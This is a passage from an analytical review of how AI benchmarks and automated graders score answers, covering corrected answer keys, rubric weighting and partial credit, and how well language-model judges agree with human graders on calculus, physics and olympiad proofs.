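where the two P's are the probabilities that the target and the draft model give to that word. If the models are identical, r is exactly 1, and this is the revised key. The original key was "less than 1", because the two passes use different routines on the graphics processor and their results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues treat this as a confusion of engineering noise with theory. But an engineer running the check on real hardware could well expect a rate just below 1, so one could also call the question ambiguous and accept either answer with a suitable explanation.

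### Which models lose most

Wrong keys should cost strong models the most points. Let w be the share of items with wrong keys and p the share of questions that a model truly answers correctly. If the model never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, then

score = (1 − w) × p, and the loss is w × p.

If 20% of the answer keys are wrong (w = 20%), a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 64% and loses 16 points, while one that knows 40% scores 32% and loses 8. The stronger model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 32. Judges that follow the key can therefore make progress among the strongest models look slower than it is.

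The results on HLE-Verified don't show this pattern. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions, averaging five attempts at each. They reported an overall gain of 7 to 10 percentage points, and a gain of 30 to 40 points on items with a corrected question or answer.

| Model | Original HLE | Gain on all items | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
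| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 7.8 | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 7.9 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 10.0 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 8.8 | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 8.2 | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 11.5 | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 9.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The two leaders gained least because their answers already matched the keys on about 20% of the defective items. The formula assumes that a model never matches a defective item's key, which is false here. Some items had a faulty question but a usable key, and a strong model may be better at guessing what the question writer meant. A model may also have seen the original keys in its training data. This table therefore doesn't support the argument that strong models lose most, which is based on the arithmetic of plainly wrong keys.

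Another surprise in the table is that the corrected questions seem to be easier for weaker models than the rest of HLE. For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on corrected questions, so corrected questions must make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. That share implies that Grok 4.1 Fast answered about 24% of the unchanged questions correctly, compared with 43% of the corrected ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two figures are almost equal, at about 48% and 49%.

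HLE's entry rule would explain this, since an easy question with a wrong key looks like one that no model can answer. Another possible explanation, which is more worrying, is that the new keys favor answers that models tend to give, so all models do well on them.

### Using models to find the errors

HLE-Verified used models in both stages. In the first, experts could re-examine an item if several strong models kept failing it. In the second, a model received the question, the answer key and earlier models' responses, and proposed a correct answer. Another model then chose one of the proposed repairs or rejected them all.

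Using repeated model failure to find wrong answer keys could favour models in two ways. It flags only keys that models disagree with, so a wrong key that matches their answers goes unnoticed. An expert who has seen a model's fluent solution may also find it harder to reach a different answer. Both effects would raise scores, especially for models with habits similar to those of the models used for checking.

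As a precaution, Zhai and colleagues had outside experts screen the items, so that models were not alone in flagging suspect ones. They did not treat agreement among models as proof of an answer, and in-house experts made the final decisions. The Qwen team's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, did not benefit unusually from the corrections. It gained 8.2 points overall, a smaller gain than four of the other six models in the table, and its gain on corrected items ranked in the middle. This is some evidence against a bias towards Qwen, but it can't rule out a bias towards language models in general, which often make the same mistakes.

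The paper's evidence on confidence is only partly helpful. On items with a faulty question, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair. Since a model doesn't see the key when it answers, this suggests that the new wording is clearer. Confidence also matched correctness more closely. On corrected items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch, fell from 63 to 28. But calibration error would fall whenever a key was changed to match an answer the model was already sure of, even if that answer was wrong.

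A better test would have experts solve a random sample of the corrected items without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer. If their answers matched the new keys about as often as experts' answers match the keys of the verified items, the models' influence would be unlikely to explain the corrections.

### Accepting several readings or dropping the item

Someone has to decide how to handle grades while a defect is still in dispute. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a procedure in advance for their benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems. When a response disagrees with the reference solution, they check both against the question as the model saw it. They look for a mistake in their own materials before they blame the model, and they apply their decision to every model.

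One problem asks for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or with respect to log N. For N², the first is 2N and the second is 2N². Zhang and colleagues accepted either interpretation, provided the response stated its convention and used it consistently.

A single ruling on an ambiguous phrase can decide whether a whole PHYRD problem counts as solved, because every subquestion must be right and each earns one point or none. On the 63 problems that ask models to derive published results, 78 of the 133 incomplete responses failed on just one subquestion.

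This procedure can miss errors because Zhang and colleagues investigate when a response disagrees with the reference. A response that matches a wrong reference may therefore pass unchecked. Graders also discover a second reading of a question only if a model's response follows it. Because rulings apply to all models, the graders must then recheck responses they have already marked.

Accepting several readings works when there are only a few and each has a definite answer. If nobody can establish an answer, it's fairer to drop the question. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, did this with MultiHiertt, a benchmark of questions about the text and tables in companies' financial reports. They used 8,874 of its questions to study when an organisation can release a model's answers without human review. OpenAI's coding agent Codex checked the grades against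 the original reports, and one of the researchers examined the cases that were still ambiguous.

Cho and Sun removed 377 questions whose answers they could not reliably determine, some because the calculation was ambiguous or undefined. Two others had no responses, which left 8,495. The model had answered each question ten times, revising as it went, and the researchers dropped all ten answers to each removed question instead of marking them wrong. On the questions used for calibration, 88.7% of the final answers were correct. Assuming questions were removed at the same rate throughout, counting them as failures would have lowered that figure to about 84.9%.

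Cho and Sun kept questions whose only problem was a wrong grade. In one, the answer key correctly listed the sum as −39, but the official grading program removed the minus sign from the model's answer and rejected it, so they repaired the program. They also found mistakes in the answer keys and applied each correction wherever the same answer to the same question came up again.

Dropping questions also has a drawback, because the score then covers only questions with clear answers, and people who ask about financial reports will not always ask clear ones. The decision to drop a question must also not depend on which models answered it well, or a developer could remove the items that hurt a favoured model. Cho and Sun tested only one system, so dropping questions could not distort a ranking. But the model that wrote the answers and the one that helped to check the grades both came from OpenAI,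 and the review could have missed any errors they share. The review did, however, find both answers that the grader had wrongly accepted and answers it had wrongly rejected.

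## Rubrics and partial credit in long answers

A worked solution or a research report can be right in some places and wrong in others, so its grade has to combine many small judgments. When a rubric's criteria are pass-or-fail, a program combines the judge's verdicts as

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for this kind of grading, applies the formula to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with about 14 criteria each. The rubric writers gave a weight of 1 to nice-to-have details, 2 to supporting points and 3 to core findings. A question with the typical mix has five details, seven supporting points and two core findings, for a total weight of 25. A report that misses one core finding and meets every other criterion scores 22/25, or 88%.

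### What the formula leaves open

The weights determine how far meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. In this example, a report that misses both core findings but meets every other criterion still scores 76%, though few experts would call it a good report.

Overlapping criteria unintentionally give extra weight to whatever they share. Suppose a rubric's weights total 25 and one core finding has a weight of 3. A report that misses the finding loses 3/25, or 12%. If the rubric lists the finding twice in slightly different words, the report loses 6/28, or 21%. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write rubrics, removes criteria only if their wording is identical. It keeps near-duplicates because merging them would take another fallible judgment, and because repetition can be a sign that a point is important. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM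 Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) filters more strictly, though this also takes judgment. Its prompt treats two criteria as overlapping if, for example, one covers at least 70% of the other's meaning, so "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" count as one.

A rubric also needs a rule for how penalties affect the score. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), 415 of 3,934 rubric criteria have negative weights. Their weights count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator, so a penalty lowers the score without changing the maximum.

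The denominator is harder to set when a valid answer can skip a step. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade legal exams, gives an example in which step A is worth four points and step B six, and a defensible answer to A means that B never arises. Dividing by ten lowers the candidate's score for taking a legitimate route, while dividing by four gives full marks for a shorter answer. Nagl leaves the choice to the examiner. Adding up the points needs no discretion, and he recommends using a program for it because language models sometimes get the sum wrong.

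### One solution, two scores

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, tested AI grading on calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. One three-point problem asks for the sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ from n = 3 to infinity. This is a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The first term is 4/729 and the ratio is 2/3, so the sum is

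(4/729) / (1 − 2/3) = 4/243.

Yu and colleagues had a language model grade one student's solution to a geometric series problem under two rubrics. The student found the right ratio and first term but left the answer unsimplified as (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3) and included a confusing, unnecessary line in the working. Under the flexible rubric, which gives full marks for coherent reasoning and an answer that simplifies to 4/243, the model awarded 3.0 out of 3, as the teaching assistant had. Under the fixed rubric, which splits the three points among three criteria, it awarded 2.0.

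| Criterion in the fixed rubric | Available | Awarded | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a geometric series and finds the ratio | 1 | 1.0 | Correct |
| Finds the first term, or renumbers the terms consistently | 1 | 0.5 | Correct term, but confusing notation around it |
| Applies the sum formula and reaches the final value | 1 | 0.5 | Correct expression, but not simplified, and no argument about a limit |
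| Total | 3 | 2.0 | |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the rubrics, since the fixed one gives credit piece by piece. But much of the missing point came from how the judge read the fixed rubric, because a literal reading could also support 3.0. The second criterion asks for the correct first term, which the student gave. The third requires an argument about a limit only from students who use partial sums, and this student used the direct formula. It offers half a point for an arithmetic slip, but the student made none. The only real ambiguity is the requirement that the final answer "must simplify to" 4/243, which could mean that the expression must equal 4/243 or that the student must do the simplifying.

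Graders often differ over how to score unclear notation. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compares a strict policy, which in practice penalised ambiguous notation and missing justifications, with a liberal one, which rewards valid ideas despite imperfect presentation. Either is a reasonable way to give partial credit, so a rubric needs to specify which one applies.

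### Errors that carry forward

Suppose another student slips on the exponent and writes the first term as 8/729, then applies the formula correctly and gets 8/243. Under the fixed rubric, the ratio earns 1 point and the first term earns 0. The third criterion could earn 0 because the final value is wrong, 0.5 because the cause was a minor slip, or 1 because the student used the formula correctly on the number they had. The total is then 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. The rubric's overall guide, however, gives 2.0 to 2.5 for a "minor algebra/indexing slip", so a careful grader could defend anything from 1.0 to 2.5.

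Examiners often use a carried-forward rule, deducting points for a mistake only once and giving credit for later steps that follow correctly from it. Automatic judges can give too much or too little credit in these cases. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a judge that credited later steps in a proof even though a basic error had made them meaningless. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes one that penalised the same flaw twice.

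Rubrics also need a rule for abandoned attempts. A student in Yu and colleagues' study began an integral the wrong way, left the attempt on the page and then solved the problem correctly. GPT-4.1-mini gave the answer 2 points out of 3. It gave 3 after the researchers added an instruction not to penalise false starts that the student later corrects.

### Different routes and different rubrics

A criterion describes a step that the rubric's author expected, so a student who reaches the answer another way may not meet it. When independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the AI's evaluations in the calculus study, they judged about 11% incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the AI mainly erred by deducting points for valid methods that the rubric didn't list and by giving too much credit to explanations that followed the familiar steps but used faulty reasoning.

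Yu and colleagues graded the harder quizzes under both rubrics and kept the higher score to protect unusual solutions. This brought the AI's scores closer to the teaching assistants' than either rubric did alone. But the comparison favours the method, because the AI's scores were on average lower than the assistants', and keeping the higher score can only raise them, which will tend to narrow the gap. The method could also reward an answer that deserved the lower score.

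Scores can differ widely even when neither grader has made a mistake. In another problem, students had to find the local maximum of x/(x² + 9). One student made errors in the derivative, found only one of the two critical points, did not show that it was a maximum and never computed the value there. The teaching assistant chose among a few broad score bands and gave 2 points, while the AI added up partial credit from four criteria and gave 5. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible.

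Sharing a rubric does not guarantee agreement. Two human reviewers who used the same criteria as the AI gave identical scores on only about 45% of 171 answers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on high-school mathematics exams with rubrics that give points for each step, where a second evaluator matched the first on 82% of 50 answers.

### Half a point for the correct shape

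*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clearer rubrics help. GPT-5.5 graded 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and from a university course in quantum mechanics. The researchers compared its scores with the official ones, revised the instructions and had it regrade everything.

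One olympiad question asks for a graph of temperature against entropy over a thermodynamic cycle and gives half a point for the correct shape. GPT-5.5 often gave this half point to graphs that curved the wrong way, even though it had the reference solution. The revised rubric required two vertical branches and a heating curve that gets steeper from left to right, and it specified which temperatures must be highest and lowest. With this rubric, GPT-5.5 stopped giving the half point to the wrong curves that the researchers had identified.

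The original rubric for a question about Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, gave one point for a diagram and two for a mathematical description. For incomplete answers, it told the grader to "determine an appropriate point allocation", which left wide discretion. The revised rubric listed five specific elements, each worth half a point or one point. One student's score fell from 2 to 0.5, the official mark. Across all 40 students, exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%.

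The researchers also clarified an eight-point thermodynamics question and regraded the 72 answers with large disagreements. The average difference from the official score fell from 38% of the available marks to 17%. Some of that improvement would probably have occurred without changing the rubric, because unusually large differences tend to shrink on regrading.

In the second full round, exact agreement over 7,058 question parts rose from 63% to 70%, and the share of parts whose scores differed by more than one point fell from 13% to 7%. Clearer rubrics explain only part of this improvement, because the three rewritten questions carried about 3.6% of the marks and GPT-5.5 also had new instructions to work page by page and locate the evidence for each score. The researchers wrote these instructions after studying disagreements on the same submissions, so the gains may be smaller on a new exam.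 Partial credit remained difficult for GPT-5.5. When the official mark was neither zero nor full, it matched that mark exactly only 33% of the time, up from 25%.

None of this affected the choice of team. In both rounds, GPT-5.5's top five of the 26 finalists were the five students the examiners had selected, though in a different order. Each finalist's total combined five exam components, so errors on individual parts could partly cancel out. The revised instructions mattered more at the earlier stage, which had a single exam. There, GPT-5.5's top ten included three of the official top ten in the first round and seven in the second.

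### Does the choice of judge still matter?

If a rubric settles what earns credit, different judges should give the same scores. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Six configurations of stronger models gave much the same scores.

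The 0.2% measures only whether some judges are more lenient overall. Disagreements about particular answers fall mostly into the remaining 4.3%. The 95.6% also includes differences in difficulty between questions, so it does not show that judges can tell two similar answers to the same question apart.

Lin's "rubric" means the official answer plus any published criteria, and he tested the two parts separately on 12 questions. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer left the ICC almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. Removing the official answer as well cut it to 0.628 and inflated scores by 0.074 of full marks. The paper's title could therefore more accurately say that grading needs an answer key. However, three of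 the 12 questions had no official answer. All three were writing tasks, and the judges barely distinguished between the answers to them under any condition.

The physics study seems to contradict this result, because GPT-5.5 had the official solution and still needed a clearer criterion, but the two studies measure different things. Lin had no human graders, so he could show only that judges agreed with one another. If every judge had rewarded the wrong curve, they would still have agreed perfectly. Pathak and colleagues could see the mistake because they compared the AI with examiners.

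Mao and colleagues also compared judges with human experts and found that accuracy varied widely between judges. Four models graded 224 real student solutions using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 1.6 points for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. No model matched the expert score on more than 38% of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points in 64 cases. In 26 of these, it differed from the expert on how serious an error was, and it often gave credit for follow-through that the rubric did not allow.

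All four judges did better on solutions written by language models, the kind benchmarks usually grade, but still differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts on 68% of those solutions and DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 37%. So Lin's result does not extend to every judge and every kind of answer. His judges are newer, and many of his questions have short official answers that leave less to interpret.

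### One prompt or many

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the judge sees the whole scoring guide and returns one score.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.
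- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for better instructions, again using artificial examples.

They tested the methods on four benchmarks with expert grades. The table gives the average error of one judge, GPT-4.1, as a percentage of the scoring range.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Metaprompting | Optimisation |
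|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 13.4 | – | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 9.8 | – | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ (biology questions) | 12.0 | 14.4 | – | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA (ordering DNA) | 3.8 | 8.6 | – | 13.3 | 18.8 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. It is clearly better on HarmBench and TwistDNA, but several differences on the other two benchmarks are too small to matter. Smaller models sometimes did better with separate calls. On the biology questions, the list of items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

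RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares these methods with weaker baseline judges, which also used a single rubric, and not with one another. On HarmBench, the baseline model Prometheus had an error of 34.6%, against 9.8% for GPT-4.1. The figure therefore mostly shows the value of a better judge, which is further evidence against applying Lin's 0.2% to all models. Lin notes that he did not test how weak a judge can be before its grades suffer.

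In the RAND report, splitting the grading into separate calls or having another model rewrite the rubric did not help the larger models. This does not show that detailed criteria are useless, because the single-rubric judge is already given every item in the biology scoring guides, which list up to 22 per question.

Criteria written by experts can help graders score consistently, as Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) found with physics exam answers in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*. Four instructors and GPT-4o first scored six broad skills from 0 to 3, then used a checklist that gave points for specific steps. Pathak and colleagues quote the instructors' intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, as rising from 0.88 to 0.94 overall, and from 0.28 to 0.89 on middling answers, where partial credit matters most. But each rubric was used on a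 different set of ten answers, so the second set may have been easier to grade consistently.

### The range of marks

When a judge gives a single overall mark, someone must also choose the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models grade 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human mark and the average model mark was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

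These differences were modest, and the best scale varied by benchmark. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on the 0 to 100 scale for STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so chance may explain some of this variation.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the numbers at the ends of the scale, not of the number of levels. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a grader could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 37 out of 50, and their result is therefore not evidence for coarse marking. Nagl's survey reports that graders agree less when criteria have finer levels, but he points out that coarse levels raise agreement partly by discarding information. With a rubric of only "met" and "not met", the calculus judge would have had no half points to award, but it would still have had to decide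 whether an unsimplified answer meets the criterion.

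## Grading mathematical proofs

Experts often give the same mathematical proof different marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, two experts independently marked, out of 7 points, 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%.

A proof question usually states the result to be proved, so the grader has to check that every step follows. But a proof in ordinary language always leaves some steps out. Luong and colleagues consider such grading partly subjective, because the grader must decide whether the writer has justified each claim in enough detail.

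How much detail a proof needs depends on its intended reader. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 specialists graded AI-written proofs from ten university subjects. In complex analysis, several AI judges gave lower scores than the specialists, who seem to have accepted proofs that omitted routine steps. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) likewise describes a course in which a language model marked students down for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed them to omit.

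The grader must also decide whether a gap is minor or fatal. Scientific American describes a session at Harvard where paid experts spent two days grading AI-written proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were small and easy to patch, the standard journals apply when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline under this standard.

### What an incomplete attempt earns

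Olympiad graders mark each problem from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for that problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* includes one for a problem asking for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show by counting that two related polynomials lack the same power of x | 2 |
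| Deduce that a third polynomial lacks two neighbouring powers of x | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also limits a solution to 6 points if the solution does not justify the reduction, 5 if the proof of the last step is flawed, and 3 if it stops after the second step. A solution loses one point for a minor gap.

Even under this scheme, a grader may have to decide whether an argument is partial or flawed. Suppose a student completes the first three steps but only part of the last. The list of steps gives one point for a partial proof of the last step, for a total of 6, but a flawed proof can earn at most 5.

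Olympiad solutions are marked from 0 to 7, and Luong and colleagues report that most receive either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 35 of the UK team's 36 marks were 0, 1, 6 or 7, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The US team received 31 such marks, and its other five were fours and fives, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

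Luong and colleagues based their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, on this pattern. It has 60 problems, half basic and half advanced, and its grading guide describes only four marks.

| Mark | Label | Quality of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | Fully correct, rigorous and complete |
| 6 | Almost | Almost correct, with minor errors |
| 1 | Partial | Mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
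| 0 | Incorrect | Completely incorrect or irrelevant |

Human experts can give any whole mark from 0 to 7, but the benchmark's judge, ProofAutoGrader, must choose one of four marks. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for that problem and the solution to grade. The prompt allows 6 points for a solution with "small gaps in logic" but not for one with "sketchy arguments", so the judge has to tell the two apart. The prompt allows 1 point only for progress that the guidelines list.

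Because the grader can give only four marks, a solution that an expert would give 4 points must get a 1 or a 6. Luong and colleagues calculated that, on a later set of 1,000 graded proofs, even a perfect grader limited to those marks would be wrong by an average of 3.9% of the scale.

### Good averages and uncertain single grades

Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's grades with those of human experts on 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 public models. They averaged each model's grades from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

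The correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87 across 170 internal systems that Google developed for the 2025 olympiad. These systems may have been more similar in ability, which would lower the correlation even if the judge were equally accurate.

A judge's marks can correlate highly with the experts' marks and still be wrong. Luong and colleagues found that the judge tends to mark too high, and a judge that added half a point to every expert mark would still correlate perfectly with the experts. On single solutions, the judge most often confused "incorrect" with "partial", but these classes are only one point apart, so these mistakes barely affect a model's average.

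Other mistakes cost more. One problem gives four positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt and asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. The model's solution used the standard inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4) and concluded that

8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt.

The model's conclusion does not follow. The sum is at least as large as each of the two quantities, but that does not establish which of them is larger. If x = 20 and the other numbers are 1, the given condition holds, since 46 ≥ 20, but the model's conclusion would mean that 16.9 ≥ 20. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, while the human grader gave the solution 0.

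The judge can also be too harsh on unusual solutions. In one geometry problem, a model used an approach that neither the reference solution nor the guidelines anticipated. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but it follows immediately once that condition is added. The human grader gave 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave 0. Luong and colleagues count this as the judge's failure, although its instructions were to reward only arguments that are "logically sound, complete, and precise". A strict human grader might also have given less than 6.

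Luong and colleagues used human grades for all their main results on proofs, and recommend the judge as an addition to human checking.

IMO-GradingBench tests how well models grade individual proofs. It contains 1,000 solutions to the advanced problems, each marked by an expert. A model sees only the problem and the solution and must choose one of four labels. Human marks of 4 to 6 count as "almost" and marks of 1 to 3 as "partial". The best model in 2025, o3, chose the right label for 54.0% of the solutions. The four classes are roughly equal in size, and random guessing would get about 25%.

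Luong and colleagues give two reasons why this result is so much worse than ProofAutoGrader's correlations. One is that averaging reduces the effect of errors on individual proofs. If a judge is typically wrong by 2 points on a single proof, and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is typically off by only about 2/√30, or 0.4 points.

The other reason is that ProofAutoGrader has a reference solution and grading guidelines, while the models tested on IMO-GradingBench have neither. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* measures the effect of these aids by having six models grade proofs from several competitions with and without them. The table gives the average error for two of the models, in points out of 7.

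| Judge | Both aids | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, all six judges gave marks that were too high, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, which makes sense because a reference proof shows one valid route but not how many marks a partial proof or a different route should earn. In Lin's study of exam answers, by contrast, the official answer mattered most and the published criteria hardly mattered.

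### Newer judges

Automatic judges from 2026 are fairly good at deciding whether a proof passes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave several models 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench along with the reference solutions, and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human decision on 85.5% of the solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Two much cheaper models did about as well.

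These figures are not comparable with o3's 54%, because the judges had a reference solution and chose between two outcomes instead of four. A judge that gave every proof a failing grade would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The choice of cut-off also affects what counts as a judge's mistake. If an expert gives a proof 4 points and the judge gives it 6, the judge is right under the four classes of IMO-GradingBench, where both marks mean "almost", but has passed a failing proof under Grayzel's rule. Grayzel had three cheap models grade all 1,000 solutions and passed only those that all three passed. Of the 45 solutions that passed despite failing with the experts, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5.

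The three models and the experts disagreed on 121 solutions. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without access to the earlier marks, and agreed with the experts on 22 and with the models on 18. Its decision usually depended on one technical point, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Another model's grades can't establish who was right, but the near-even split suggests that many of these disagreements were not obvious mistakes by the three models.

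Judging a proof is harder without a reference solution. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models without one on three sets of competition proofs, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs passed and the share of flawed proofs failed, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest.

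Naik and colleagues read the judgments that had passed flawed proofs and found that judges sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves. One of their prompts makes use of this by asking the judge to repair the proof and fail it if the repair is more than trivial. This helps to expose gaps, although the judge still has to decide what counts as trivial. Stricter prompts do not always improve grading. One that demanded step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

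Newer judges also do poorly when the errors are subtle and the full scale is in use. The researchers made the 48 solutions that the two experts marked by planting errors in correct proofs, choosing each error to lower the mark by a certain number of points. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 against the expert marks, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. With both aids, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were 1.4 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.7 points too low. All 48 solutions came from six problems, and planted errors may be harder to spot than the errors models make in their own proofs.

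The same researchers got better results from some models with a procedure in which the model writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those marks are and settles on one. Compared with taking the most common of 16 separate grades, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66.

Automatic judges also have trouble grading university-level proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues consider GPT-5.2 Pro the judge closest to their specialists, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the specialists failed. The overall pass rates, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 67.7% for the specialists, understate this disagreement because the model also failed some proofs that the specialists passed.

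The direction of the error can depend on the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 too high, while Grok 4's scores in complex analysis were 0.15 too low. A benchmark that mixes subjects could therefore favour models that are strong where the judge is lenient.

### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A judge can find an error and still give the wrong mark. Some of the clearest examples come from RealMath-Eval, Mao and colleagues' benchmark of high-school exam answers. It contains 16 student answers to each of 14 problems, on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. For comparison, the researchers had small and mid-sized language models write another 224 solutions in the role of a student, and experts graded both sets the same way.

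The table shows each judge's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its mark and the expert's) and the share of answers on which it was at least two points off.

| Judge | Student answers: squared error | Student answers: 2+ points off | Model answers: squared error | Model answers: 2+ points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 26.3% | 1.42 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 28.7% | 1.24 | 12.8% |
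| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 41.1% | 2.55 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 48.7% | 7.12 | 43.4% |

Two people marked the same 50 student answers, and their scores never differed by two points or more. An unclear rubric therefore probably explains few of the automatic judges' large errors.

Mao and colleagues found that the students' errors were more varied than the models' and harder for a language model to predict, which may explain why the judges did worse on the students' answers. Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main reason. When they rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard form, Gemini 3 Pro was still at least two points off on 89% of them. The results on model-written answers are more relevant to AI benchmarks, but stronger models may make different errors from the small models used here.

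One exam problem asks students to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove an inequality about it. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a major error but gave credit for much of the later work on the wrong function, awarding 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In another answer, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro noted both faults and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

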